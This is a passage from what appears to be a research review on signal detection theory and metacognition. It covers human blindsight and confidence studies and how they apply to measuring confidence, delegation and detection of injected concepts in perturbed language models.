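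Lamy and colleagues corrected for lucky guesses in roughly this way. Morales and colleagues object that the correction assumes a sharp boundary between processed and unprocessed targets, whereas signal detection theory assumes that evidence varies continuously in strength. A sharp boundary also can't explain why people sometimes report seeing a target whose location they got wrong. In simulations, the correction removed only part of the difference in underlying performance. A researcher who compares only a language model's correct answers, with and without noise, would run into the same problem.

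### Equal accuracy, different reports

In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) looked for two masking conditions with equal accuracy. They briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a metacontrast mask. People said which shape it was, and then whether they had seen it or guessed. With this kind of mask, accuracy falls and then rises again as the delay between shape and mask grows, so two different delays can produce the same accuracy.

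Accuracy was nearly the same at gaps of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but at 33 milliseconds people more often said they had guessed. Lau and Passingham named this difference relative blindsight. Patients with blindsight deny seeing anything at all, but relative blindsight doesn't require that. Morales and colleagues put the difference in "seen" reports at only about 10%.

*Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006) reproduces the main findings from the brain scans. Part of the prefrontal cortex was more active at the longer gap, where people reported seeing more. The parietal cortex was more active on correct trials than on incorrect ones, but its activity did not differ between the two gaps. Without matching, researchers could easily have mistaken parietal activity for a sign of awareness.

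### Whether people judged the same feature

Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and got the same pattern at gaps of 35 and 105 milliseconds, but they dispute the interpretation. At 35 milliseconds, the target and mask blend into one image with four small black triangles. Their position reveals the shape, so a person can infer "diamond" without seeing a diamond. At 105 milliseconds, the shape is visible. People might be equally accurate with either cue and still be less willing to say they "saw" a shape they had inferred. Jannati and Di Lollo call this last step speculative.

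The criterion content had changed, so Jannati and Di Lollo designed a task with the same cue at every gap. The target was two columns of dots, and 22 new participants said which column was missing a dot. Accuracy at 28 milliseconds matched accuracy at 250, and accuracy at 56 matched accuracy at 112. The "seen" reports did not differ within either pair. This supports their explanation, though 22 people may be too few to reveal a small effect, and the stimuli also differed from the original ones in other ways.

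They then told 11 new participants to press the button if they "think that" they saw the target, rather than if they "actually saw" it. "Seen" reports rose markedly, but accuracy did not change, so the new wording had shifted the criterion for reporting. The rise was largest at intermediate gaps, which shows that a change of criterion can alter the difference between two conditions as well as the overall number of reports.

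Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, defend the original finding of relative blindsight. They cite later work by Maniscalco and Lau, who found the effect again after better matching the criterion content of the stimuli and measuring performance with d' instead of percentage correct. But they describe the effect as small, and Lau's laboratory has moved on to other methods.

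Peters and colleagues also answer an objection from Balsdon and Azzopardi, who had people rate their confidence from 1 to 4 and found that the difference between conditions disappeared when they counted every rating above 1 as "seen". Peters and colleagues compare this to defining "overweight" as more than 50 pounds. Nearly everyone in the United States and Hong Kong would then count as overweight, which would hide a real difference between the two populations. They are right that an extreme criterion can hide a real effect, but their analogy assumes that the cut-off is the same in both places. If people apply a stricter standard for "seen" at one gap than at the other, their reports can differ even when the underlying experience does not.

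Relative blindsight also occurs without a mask. Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, showed 15 people tilted stripes buried in random dots. In one condition they halved the contrast of both the stripes and the dots, which kept the signal-to-noise ratio the same. Accuracy, measured as d', did not differ reliably between the two contrast levels, but people were more confident at the higher contrast and answered faster (877 milliseconds on average, against 908). So confidence seems to depend partly on the absolute strength of the signal, and the difference in speed suggests that processing differed despite the similar accuracy.

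### The criterion objection to unconscious perception

A stronger claim than relative blindsight is that people can perceive a stimulus with no awareness of it at all. The usual evidence is that they answer better than chance on trials where they report not seeing the stimulus. Ian Phillips's *Consciousness and Criterion* argues that such studies don't adequately test whether the person was conscious of the stimulus. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, an exchange with Ned Block, Phillips uses signal detection theory to argue that someone who reports seeing nothing may have had an experience too weak to meet their criterion for reporting it.

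Suppose that on each trial a simulated observer receives a single number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The observer answers correctly if the number is positive and incorrectly if it is negative, so they are right 69% of the time. If they say "seen" only when the number is more than 1 away from zero, they call 62% of trials unseen and are right on 61% of those. If they lower the cut-off to 0.2, they call only 14% unseen, and their accuracy on those drops to 52.5%. The first result looks like unconscious perception, but it comes from applying a strict cut-off for "seen" to a single source of evidence.

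Results from finer rating scales tend to support Phillips. According to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026), both blindsight and unconscious perception seem to disappear when people can choose among several degrees of experience instead of only "seen" and "not seen". The review still allows that both may exist.

Peters and colleagues reply that researchers shouldn't discard every effect that depends on a criterion, because where people place the criterion may be informative about what they experience. Even high confidence doesn't establish whether someone experienced a stimulus. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) tested more than 5,000 people, including 200 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing unusual. That group still performed above chance on a question about the unexpected stimulus. They may have processed it unconsciously,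 or they may have had a faint experience that they did not consider unusual.

### Forcing a choice between two intervals

In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau had people bet on their guesses instead of asking them whether they had seen anything. In each trial, people watched two short sequences of masks. One contained a striped patch that tilted left or right, and the other had a blank in its place. People guessed a tilt for both and bet on the guess they felt more confident in. If they perceived the patch only unconsciously, they would get its tilt right more than half the time but bet on it no more often than on the blank.

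Everyone must place one bet per trial, so a cautious person can't express caution by saying "unseen". *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024) explains that a preference for one interval doesn't distort the result in a particular direction, because the patch is equally likely to come first or second. Someone who always bets on the first interval will bet on the patch half the time, which is chance.

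Nine people each completed 2,600 trials, and three returned for a version with feedback. As soon as people could identify the tilt better than chance, they could also bet on the patch better than chance. When they identified the tilt 75% of the time, they bet on the patch about 69% of the time. Peters and Lau found the same shortfall in a simulated observer that used all the available evidence perfectly, so the shortfall need not mean a loss of awareness. It arises because noise in both intervals affects the bet, while noise in only one affects the tilt judgment, so the blank sometimes looks more convincing than the patch by chance.

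They also made the simulated observer's bets less reliable by adding noise, to imitate perception without awareness. This worsened the fit to the human data, reducing the share of variance explained from 56.5% to 56.3% with the weakest noise and to 53.9% with the strongest. The data therefore give little support to a large gap between perception and awareness, but a small one is harder to exclude.

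People might also bet on an interval just because they noticed a patch in it, without being aware of the patch's tilt. Peters and Lau found that people did not favour the interval with the patch when they had misjudged its tilt, which suggests that they were judging their answers and not just detecting a patch. Later experiments put a stimulus in both intervals and the relevant feature in only one. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* (2020) compared emotional faces with neutral ones and found no unconscious perception.

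In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) showed twelve people two vertical lines, one above the other, in each of two intervals. In one interval the upper line was slightly to the left or right of the lower one, and in the other the lines were aligned. Participants judged the direction of the offset in both intervals, then chose the interval in which it was more visible. Some trials had a mask. Others had no mask, and a special display showed the lines for 1 to 3 milliseconds.

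With the shortest gap before the mask, people got the direction right 58.0% of the time and chose the correct interval 50.8% of the time. The evidence was too weak to say whether the choice of interval was at chance. Without a mask, at the shortest duration, the figures were 55.1% and 46.8%, and the evidence favoured chance for the choice of interval, which is the pattern one would expect from unconscious perception.

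Amerio and colleagues then applied a stricter test. If people are unaware of an offset, their choice of interval should not depend on whether they got the offset's direction right. At the second-shortest duration without a mask, people chose the interval with the offset on 51.5% of trials when they got the direction right and 42.7% when they got it wrong. Something about the offset had influenced their choices, so Amerio and colleagues call the evidence for unconscious perception inconclusive.

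Their data also show a limit of the method. At the shortest unmasked duration, people chose the first interval on 57.6% of trials when it contained the offset and on 64.0% when it didn't. Randomising the order prevents this preference for the first interval from being mistaken for awareness, but a strong preference can still hide a weak sensitivity.

### Masking, scrambling and inattention

People can also miss something because their attention is elsewhere. In the attentional blink, they watch a rapid stream of images and often miss a second target that appears about 180 to 450 milliseconds after the first. Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, compared this with masking at equal accuracy. Their 30 participants looked for an illusory triangle, which appears when notched discs line up. The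 researchers adjusted the mask's contrast until people were as accurate under masking as during the blink. They also kept these two conditions out of the blocks that contained the very easy and very hard ones, so that people would not rate their confidence relative to those.

Accuracy was matched between masking and the attentional blink, and so was how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Noorman and colleagues then trained classifiers to read the stimulus from electrical activity on the scalp. At 75–95 milliseconds, the classifiers read simple contrast about equally well in both conditions. At 200–250 milliseconds, they read the illusory triangle less well under masking than during the blink. By 375–475 milliseconds, this difference was gone. Masking and inattention had thus produced the same behaviour through different processing.

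Noorman and colleagues kept every trial and every participant. They warn that selecting the trials on which people said they missed the target, as researchers who study inattention often do, brings back the criterion problem and biases the sample.

In another comparison at equal accuracy, the reports did differ. In *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020) had people look for animals in a stream of pictures. They made the animals hard to spot either by scrambling the pictures or by placing the animals within the attentional blink. The 35 people in the analysis were right 69.3% of the time with scrambling and 70.0% with the blink. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in the blink condition, and most of the difference came from trials where they said there was no animal.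 The evidence was modest, with p-values of 0.036 overall and 0.046 for the "no" answers.

Kellij and colleagues suggest that the strength of the evidence may vary more among scrambled animals than among animals shown during the attentional blink. This explanation is simpler than the idea that people know more about their own lapses of attention than about poor images. The table below uses an invented case in which evidence from pictures without an animal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The observer says "no animal" when the evidence is below 0.5, and says it confidently when the evidence is below 0.

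| Evidence when an animal is present | Animals missed | Misses with a confident "no" | Correct "no" answers given confidently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 30.9% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| Mean 1.25, standard deviation 1.5 | 30.9% | 65.6% | 72.3% |

The observer has the same accuracy and follows the same rule in both rows. But with the wider spread, more of the missed animals produce very weak evidence, so the observer is confidently wrong more often. Confidence becomes a less reliable guide to whether the observer is right, even though the observer's ability to judge their own evidence has not changed.

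### Matching a perturbed model with an intact one

For language models, the analogous approach is to compare a perturbed model with an intact one that is equally accurate because its questions are harder. Suppose an experiment gives these results:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | "I am not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | ordinary | 80% | 20% |
| Perturbed | ordinary | 60% | 35% |
| Intact | harder | 60% | 35% |

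The intact model hedges just as often as the noised model when it is equally inaccurate, so the results show no sign of anything beyond the usual relation between errors and doubt. The first two rows alone would suggest that the noise made the model report its own impairment. The model might still have some self-knowledge, since tracking its own errors would produce the same pattern. If the intact model had hedged on only 25% of the harder questions, the noise would have had an effect that accuracy does not explain. Noise sometimes raises confidence, so the noised model could also hedge less than an equally inaccurate intact model.

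The harder questions must not differ from the ordinary ones in a way that by itself makes a model more likely to hedge. If they concern obscure treaties, the intact model may hedge because the names are unfamiliar, while the perturbed model hedges over familiar names for another reason. The two models would then be equally accurate but hedge on different grounds, which is a change of criterion content, as with the little triangles. A researcher can test for this by training a classifier to tell the two sets of questions apart by text alone. If it succeeds, the sets need closer matching on topic, length and form of answer. Giving both sets to both models also helps, because it separates the effect of the noise from the effect of the questions.

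The intact model will miss some questions by bad luck in any one run and get some of them right the next time, so the researcher should choose the harder questions using one set of runs and compare reports using a fresh set. Matching accuracy at a single level may also mislead, so it is safer to vary the noise and the difficulty and compare reports across the whole range of accuracy. Peters and Lau suggest comparing accuracy and confidence across conditions in a similar way for human observers.

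Even with well-chosen questions, two models can reach 60% accuracy in different ways. An intact model might get the same 60% of the questions right every time, while a perturbed model might have a 60% chance on every question. The intact model's confidence could in principle separate its right answers from its errors perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1. If the perturbed model's confidence reflected only its chance of being right on each question, it would be the same every time, and the AUROC would be 0.5. As in the scrambled-picture experiment, the difference would come from how accuracy varies across questions, not from how well each model monitors itself. Researchers can check for this more easily than they could with people, because they can ask a model the same question many times without it remembering earlier attempts. They can then match the spread of accuracy across questions as well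 as the average.

The two-interval method can also be used with language models. A researcher could ask a model two questions, disturb the activations for only one, and then ask which answer is more likely to be right, rather than where the disturbance was, as in localization tasks. Because the model has to choose, a general reluctance to express doubt can't determine the result. The researcher would still have to swap the order of the questions, in case the model favours the first, and compare the results with those from pairs in which one question is simply harder.

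Matching a perturbed model and an intact one on accuracy doesn't make their internal processing the same. When asked for a date, the perturbed model may have the right one in its early layers and lose it later, whereas the intact model, given a harder question, may never have learned the answer. The noise may also disturb the layers that produce the report. If the two models report different levels of doubt, the researcher can rule out average accuracy as the explanation, but can't yet conclude that the perturbed model has detected anything about its own state.

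## Scoring confidence when noise has been added

Noise that makes a model less accurate may also lower its confidence, but noise can raise confidence too, and has done so in people, monkeys and artificial networks. Before interpreting a noised model's reports, a researcher needs to know how confidence would respond in a system that has no information about the noise.

### How noise can raise confidence

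Suppose an observer judges whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. On each trial, the observer's evidence is a single number, which has a mean of 1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, and a standard deviation of σ in both cases. The observer answers "right" if the number is positive and "left" if it is negative, and reports high confidence whenever the number is more than 1.5 away from zero.

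With σ = 1, the observer is right on 84% of trials and highly confident on 31%. If σ rises to 2, accuracy falls to 69%, but the share of trials with high confidence rises to 51%. The average evidence stays the same, but the evidence varies more from trial to trial, so more trials land beyond 1.5 in either direction, including the wrong one.

An observer who knew about the extra noise would demand more evidence. If the two directions are equally common, evidence x favours the chosen answer by odds of

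e^(2|x|/σ²) to 1

With σ = 1, evidence of 1.5 gives odds of 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of being right. With σ = 2, the same evidence gives odds of about 2 to 1, or 68%. To keep the 95% standard, the observer would have to raise the cut-off to 6, and would then report high confidence on only 0.6% of trials.

| Evidence for rightward motion, and cut-off | Accuracy | High-confidence answers | Accuracy of those answers |
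|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, σ = 1, cut-off 1.5 | 84% | 31% | 98% |
| Mean 1, σ = 2, cut-off 1.5 | 69% | 51% | 79% |
| Mean 1, σ = 2, cut-off 6 | 69% | 0.6% | 96% |
| Mean 0.5, σ = 1, cut-off 1.5 | 69% | 18% | 87% |

An observer who leaves the cut-off at 1.5 has a fixed criterion. Their reports are state-dependent because they change with the noise, but they change in the wrong direction. An observer who raises the cut-off to 6 needs information about how noisy the evidence is, which is closer to what people usually mean by knowing one's own uncertainty.

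But a fall in confidence doesn't prove that an observer is tracking noise. The last row of the table describes a perturbation that weakens the evidence instead of making it more variable. Accuracy falls to 69% again, but this time high-confidence responses also fall, from 31% to 18%, with no change in the criterion. Noise added to a language model's early layers may likewise weaken the signal in later layers as well as make it more variable, and confidence would then fall even with a fixed criterion.

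### Experiments on people and monkeys

In *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy*, Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2012) used weak magnetic pulses to add noise to people's vision. A small bar appeared for 33 milliseconds, and people pressed one of four keys to report which way it tilted and whether their confidence was high or low. The pulse came 100 milliseconds after the bar appeared. In half of the blocks it went to the visual cortex, and in the other half to the top of the head, where it should cause similar sounds and sensations without disturbing vision. The researchers set the pulse's strength at 80% of the level at which each person began to see flashes of light.

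Pulses to the visual cortex lowered d' in all six people analyzed, by 0.16 on average, or about 2.5% fewer correct answers. High-confidence answers became more common in five of the six and stayed level in the other. Rahnev and colleagues compared five explanations, including a weaker signal and a separate unconscious route to the answer. The best fit was a 12% increase in the standard deviation of the evidence, with no change in its average. That would reduce a d' of 1.5 to 1.34, which matches the observed drop.

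Under all five explanations, people used the same criteria in both conditions, so comparing the explanations didn't test whether people had changed their criteria. Rahnev and colleagues doubt that they had, because nobody noticed a difference in how the bars looked and the gap in confidence was largest in the first pair of blocks, whereas deliberate adjustment should have taken time to develop. They acknowledge that settling this would require mixing both kinds of pulse within a block. They also expect the effect only with slight noise. In another laboratory, stronger pulses that cut accuracy by about 20% also lowered people's reported awareness, perhaps because people noticed the impairment and became more cautious.

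Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, randomly mixed noisy ("volatile") trials with ordinary ones. Each trial showed a cloud of dots, some share of which moved together. This share stayed constant in ordinary trials, but in volatile trials it varied around the same average, changing on every video frame, 75 times a second. Recordings from motion-sensitive areas of the macaque brain indicated that volatility made the neural evidence more variable while hardly changing its average.

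Three people rated their confidence after watching the dots for 200 milliseconds. They were more confident when the motion was volatile, especially when it was weak. A monkey could sometimes take a "sure bet", a small, certain reward, instead of judging the direction. It did so less often when the motion was volatile. Volatility had no reliable effect on any individual's accuracy, although the pooled data showed a small drop. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, a later study, also found higher confidence with volatile motion.

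The monkey was more accurate when it turned down the sure bet than when it wasn't offered one, so its choices reflected the strength of the evidence on each trial rather than chance. It could evidently tell strong evidence from weak without allowing for the extra noise.

Zylberberg and colleagues found that a model that converts evidence into confidence in the same way on all trials fitted the monkey's choices much better than one that uses a different conversion for volatile trials. In a third version, the observer could gradually work out which kind of trial it was watching, but the best fit gave the correct conversion a weight of only 1% after a full second. The mean and variance of the motion signal identify volatile trials with 90% accuracy, so confidence did not draw on information that was available. The researchers don't think this would hold in every task, and they had never told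 anyone that volatility varied.

People sometimes become more cautious when a stimulus is noisy. In *Unexpected arousal modulates the influence of sensory noise on confidence* (Allen, Frank and colleagues, 2016), 29 people judged the average direction of moving dots whose directions had a standard deviation of either 15 or 25 degrees. Just before the dots appeared, the screen briefly showed a disgusted or neutral face, with a mask to hide its expression. After neutral faces, people needed more evidence to report a given level of confidence when the dots' directions varied more. After disgusted faces, which widened their pupils and sped up their hearts, this difference disappeared.

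The more variable dots also lowered d' considerably, so the extra caution may reflect a harder task. The comparison between faces is easier to interpret, because the faces changed how confidence responded to noise without affecting d' or metacognitive efficiency. Noise added to a language model could similarly change its stated confidence for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answer, if the noise reaches the layers that produce the statement of confidence.

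*Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) reviews more than 50 studies in which confidence and accuracy diverged. For most of them, Rahnev favours an explanation called variance neglect, in which people don't allow enough for an increase in the variability of their evidence. The neglect can be partial. People adjust their criteria when two conditions differ greatly in noise, but the criteria stay too close together. The review also describes exceptions, including experiments in which people were less confident about the average colour of a set of patches when the patches varied more.

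Artificial networks show the same effect. The review describes an experiment by Shekhar and Rahnev in which three kinds of network were more confident about stronger stimuli at equal accuracy. The researchers inspected the networks' internal evidence directly and confirmed that it was more variable for those stimuli. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* reproduced the brain-stimulation result by adding random noise to the first layer of a neural network, which lowered d' and raised confidence. Noise in the next-to-last layer instead reduced type 2 sensitivity more than d'. The layer where a researcher adds noise may therefore determine whether it mainly affects the answers or the confidence in them.

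### Type 2 ROC area and meta-d'

Discrimination, another name for type 2 sensitivity, is separate from both average confidence and calibration. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has perfect average calibration but no discrimination.

Researchers measure discrimination with a type 2 ROC curve. They choose a confidence level, count every answer above it as confident, and plot the type 2 hit rate against the type 2 false-alarm rate. Repeating this for every level produces the curve. The area under it is the AUROC introduced earlier, computed from the system's own confidence instead of a probe's.

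Suppose the observer watching the dots reports a graded confidence equal to the evidence's distance from zero. The type 2 ROC area is then 0.80 when σ = 1 and 0.66 when σ = 2. The area is smaller because the evidence predicts the right answer less reliably, although the observer reads it just as well.

Meta-d' measures type 2 sensitivity on the same scale as d'. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed type 2 curve if its confidence used exactly the same evidence as its answer. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' gives metacognitive efficiency, also called the M-ratio. In the example, doubling the noise lowers both d' and meta-d' from 2 to 1, so the M-ratio is 1 at both noise levels. Someone with a d' of 2 but a type 2 area of 0.66 would have a meta-d' of 1 and an M-ratio of 0.5.

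The M-ratio can't show whether the observer is tracking the noise. Among trials with σ = 2, an observer who allows for the noise is less confident overall than one who doesn't, but both rank the trials in the same order of confidence. Their type 2 areas and M-ratios are therefore the same.

The difference does appear when a researcher pools equal numbers of trials from both noise levels. Confidence based only on distance from zero then has an area of 0.67, and confidence that also allows for the noise has an area of 0.75. Pooling is usually risky, because a system can score well just by recognising which stimuli are easy. The risk is smaller with noise in a language model's activations, as long as the noise can't be inferred from the model's answers.

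### Why noise can raise measured efficiency

Noise can also make metacognitive efficiency appear to improve. Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev (2019), in *Sensory Noise Increases Metacognitive Efficiency*, assume that sensory noise affects both the answer and the confidence, and that confidence then picks up some additional noise of its own. With μ for the strength of the signal, σₛ for the sensory noise and σₘ for the additional noise,

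d' = μ / σₛ

meta-d' = μ / √(σₛ² + σₘ²)

M-ratio = σₛ / √(σₛ² + σₘ²)

If sensory noise and confidence noise both equal 1, the M-ratio is 0.71. Doubling the sensory noise raises it to 0.89, because the confidence noise is unchanged and now makes up a smaller part of the total. Someone who looked only at the M-ratio might wrongly conclude that the added noise had improved the observer's self-monitoring.

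Bang and colleagues tested the prediction by reducing people's sensory noise through practice. Over seven days of training, 12 people got better at detecting a striped patch, while their M-ratio fell. In an online experiment, 178 people showed the same pattern within 97 trials on each of two tasks. The researchers also made the evidence more variable by combining trials with different contrasts, and the M-ratio rose. The formula predicts that a stronger signal should not change the M-ratio, because μ cancels. In the training experiment, stronger stimuli raised d' from 0.82 to 2.85, while the M-ratio went from 1.02 to 0.98.

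Combining contrasts also mixes easy and hard trials, so confidence ratings can vary with an obvious difference in difficulty. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) examines a similar problem with staircases, procedures that adjust difficulty to hold performance steady. Researchers had generally assumed that staircases don't affect the metacognitive score. Question sets for language models almost always vary in difficulty too, so a high M-ratio may partly reflect the mixture of questions.

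The formula covers noise that affects the answer and the confidence equally. Noise injected into a language model may also reach whatever produces its confidence, which would increase σₘ. If both kinds of noise doubled from 1 to 2, the M-ratio would stay at 0.71. The M-ratio could rise, fall or stay the same depending on where the noise goes, and none of these results alone would show whether the model had detected the noise.

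*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets from people. An ideal measure would give the same score when the stimuli become easier, but meta-d' and type 2 ROC area both rose sharply, with effect sizes of 2.47 and 2.29. An effect size of 1 means a shift of one standard deviation, and 0.8 counts as large. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d' by d', did much better, with an effect size of −0.18, so it slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d' from meta-d' overcorrected more, with an effect size of −0.58.

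Performance therefore still affects the M-ratio, though only weakly in these data. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* also notes that experiments and simulations have challenged the M-ratio's independence from performance. Rahnev found that the M-ratio also rises with average confidence (effect size 0.27), which matters here because noise can change average confidence. Meta-uncertainty, which estimates how unsure people are about the reliability of their own evidence, was the measure least affected by performance (effect size 0.06), but its estimates were much less precise than those of the other measures.

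Rahnev suggests using meta-uncertainty together with at least one other measure when performance differs between conditions. For a noised model, it would still be better to match accuracy between conditions as well. Rahnev's results also suggest using at least 100 trials for each score, because scores from odd and even trials agreed closely with that many and poorly with 50. All the datasets came from tasks with two possible answers, which most of the measures require. True-or-false questions would therefore be better for testing a language model than open-ended ones, although type 2 ROC area works for both.

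### Stated confidence and answer probabilities in language models

A researcher can get a confidence score from a language model by asking for one or by reading the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the average log-probability per token:

(1/L) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and each term is the log-probability of a token given everything before it. The paper uses this score to draw type 2 ROC curves for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A large area under the curve shows that the model has a readable state, but does not show that the model can report it.

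A model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence contained information that its token probabilities did not. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and an expected calibration error of 0.12. This error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

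*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) degraded photographs in six realistic ways and asked two small models questions about them. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, while their stated confidence did no better than chance. This shows only that the token probabilities carried information missing from the models' reports, which is a weaker finding than the word "know" in the title suggests. Even an accurate report would not have shown privileged access, because the degraded picture was part of the input.

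Stated confidence can also stay about the same when accuracy falls. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested three models, including Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini, on corrupted images. In one task, accuracy fell slightly as the corruption worsened, but stated confidence stayed fairly stable and was higher than accuracy at every level of corruption. The gap widened most clearly with Gaussian noise and only slightly with blur or image compression.

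Stated confidence that stays flat as noise increases may reflect variance neglect or, more simply, a learned habit of writing a high number after almost any answer. Measuring discrimination at each noise level would help to separate these explanations. If confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones but is too high overall, the model is using some evidence without allowing for its poorer quality. If confidence doesn't distinguish them at all, there is little reason to think it reflects evidence about the answer.

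The models in this study sometimes refused to answer when the corruption was severe. Dropping those questions from the analysis can make accuracy and calibration look better, and it removes cases in which the model may have been expressing doubt. Researchers should report the refusal rate alongside the scores for answered questions.

Token probabilities can be overconfident too. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added background noise to recordings and had OpenAI's Whisper model transcribe them. When the noise was loud compared with the speech, 10–20% of the tokens were wrong despite having a probability above 0.7. This is consistent with the good result for probabilities on degraded photographs, because that result concerned discrimination, and probabilities can rank answers well while still being too high. Huo and colleagues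 then lowered the confidence of suspicious tokens after transcription, which reduced the calibration error by 58% in the noisiest range. This correction makes the scores more useful but gives Whisper no new information about its own state.

Few studies have perturbed a language model internally and scored its own confidence in these terms. Hager and colleagues used dropout, but they scored a probe rather than the model's own confidence. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) comes closer, because it applies the M-ratio to models after quantisation, which stores their weights less precisely and so changes many of them slightly. Bang and colleagues' formula shows that a change in the M-ratio after quantisation could come from noisier answers, noisier confidence or both.

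The choice of confidence scale may also affect the results, so an experiment with noise should keep the scale and wording identical in every condition. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses meta-d' to study how a model's scores depend on the scale it is given. Researchers have tested these methods on language models, but have hardly begun to combine them with random noise in the activations.

### Delegating and opting out

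Writing a number costs a model nothing. Opt-out tasks, which researchers first developed for animals, give doubt a consequence. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the idea for 17 language models in the Delegate Game:

1. The model answers the test questions in a separate baseline run.
2. The model and a simulated teammate each answer 50 other questions, and the model learns which of the teammate's answers were right.
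3. For each test question, the model either answers it or passes it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible between them.

If a model has useful information about its own ability, it should delegate the questions it got wrong in the baseline run. But it could also delegate questions simply because they look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features of the questions and an estimate of their difficulty. After these controls, delegation was only weakly related to baseline errors, with correlations of at most about 0.3 to 0.5, and the relationship varied between question sets. Models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked. Ackerman can't rule out that some cues escaped the controls, or that training had taught the models which kinds of question they tend to get wrong.

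Some models were reluctant to delegate, which Ackerman attributes to their training. This reluctance reflects a model's criterion, or threshold for delegating, so the number of questions it delegates is weak evidence of self-knowledge on its own. Whether it delegates the questions it would get wrong is more informative.

Delegation has an advantage over a vague request for high or low confidence, because the teammate's accuracy determines where the criterion should be. If the observer watching the dots has a teammate who is right 80% of the time, the observer should delegate whenever their own chance of being right is below 80%. This happens when the evidence is within 0.69 of zero if σ = 1, and within 2.77 if σ = 2.

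| Noise and cut-off | Trials delegated | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, cut-off 0.69 | 33% | 89% |
| σ = 2, cut-off 0.69 | 24% | 75% |
| σ = 2, cut-off 2.77 | 78% | 81% |

An observer who ignores the added noise delegates less when they need more help, and the pair does worse than the teammate would alone. An observer who allows for the noise hands most trials to the teammate. A language model could show the same contrast. If noise lowers its accuracy and it delegates less, it may be using a fixed criterion. If it delegates more, it could be tracking the noise, but weaker evidence would also have this effect, as it did with high-confidence answers.

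Ackerman didn't add noise to the models. A researcher who did would need a new baseline with the noise on, because the noised model may make different mistakes from the intact one. The researcher would also be wise to give feedback only on the teammate's answers, as Ackerman did. If the model received feedback on its own answers under noise, it could learn from the transcript that it was doing badly and delegate more without any access to its internal state.

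## Asking a model whether a concept was injected, and ruling out a push towards "yes"

A researcher can ask a perturbed model whether it has noticed the perturbation, instead of asking how confident it is. In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers inject a concept and ask the model a yes-or-no question. A perturbation can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so much of the later work focuses on separating detection from this bias.

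### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, of which Opus 4.1 was the newest. The main experiment had five steps:

1. Pick 50 words at random. Prompt the model with "Tell me about" and one of the words, and record the residual stream at the last token before its reply.
2. Subtract the average activation for other words. What remains is the vector for that concept.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
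4. On an injection trial, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the model's reply. On a control trial, add nothing.
5. Have a second model judge the reply. A success must be coherent, say yes, name the right concept, and claim detection before mentioning the concept.

The order in the last step matters because a model can detect an injection from its own output. In one trial, Opus 4.1 first answered that it detected nothing, then wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then changed its answer to yes.

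Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best setting, which was a strength of 2 about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 also did well. The other models succeeded less often, and the more capable of them were not consistently better. The standard models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, also gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

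These rates suggest that Opus 4.1 has a strict criterion. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. With 20% hits, d' would be about 1.0 if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, and about 1.7 if it were 0.5%. The criterion c would be about 1.4 in the first case and 1.7 in the second, and both values indicate a strong bias towards "no". The hit rate may also be higher than 20%, because Lindsey did not count trials on which the model said yes but named the wrong concept.

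### The four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if it describes its internal state in a way that meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, which makes it a state-dependent report.
- Internality: the influence of the state on the description does not pass through text the model has already written.
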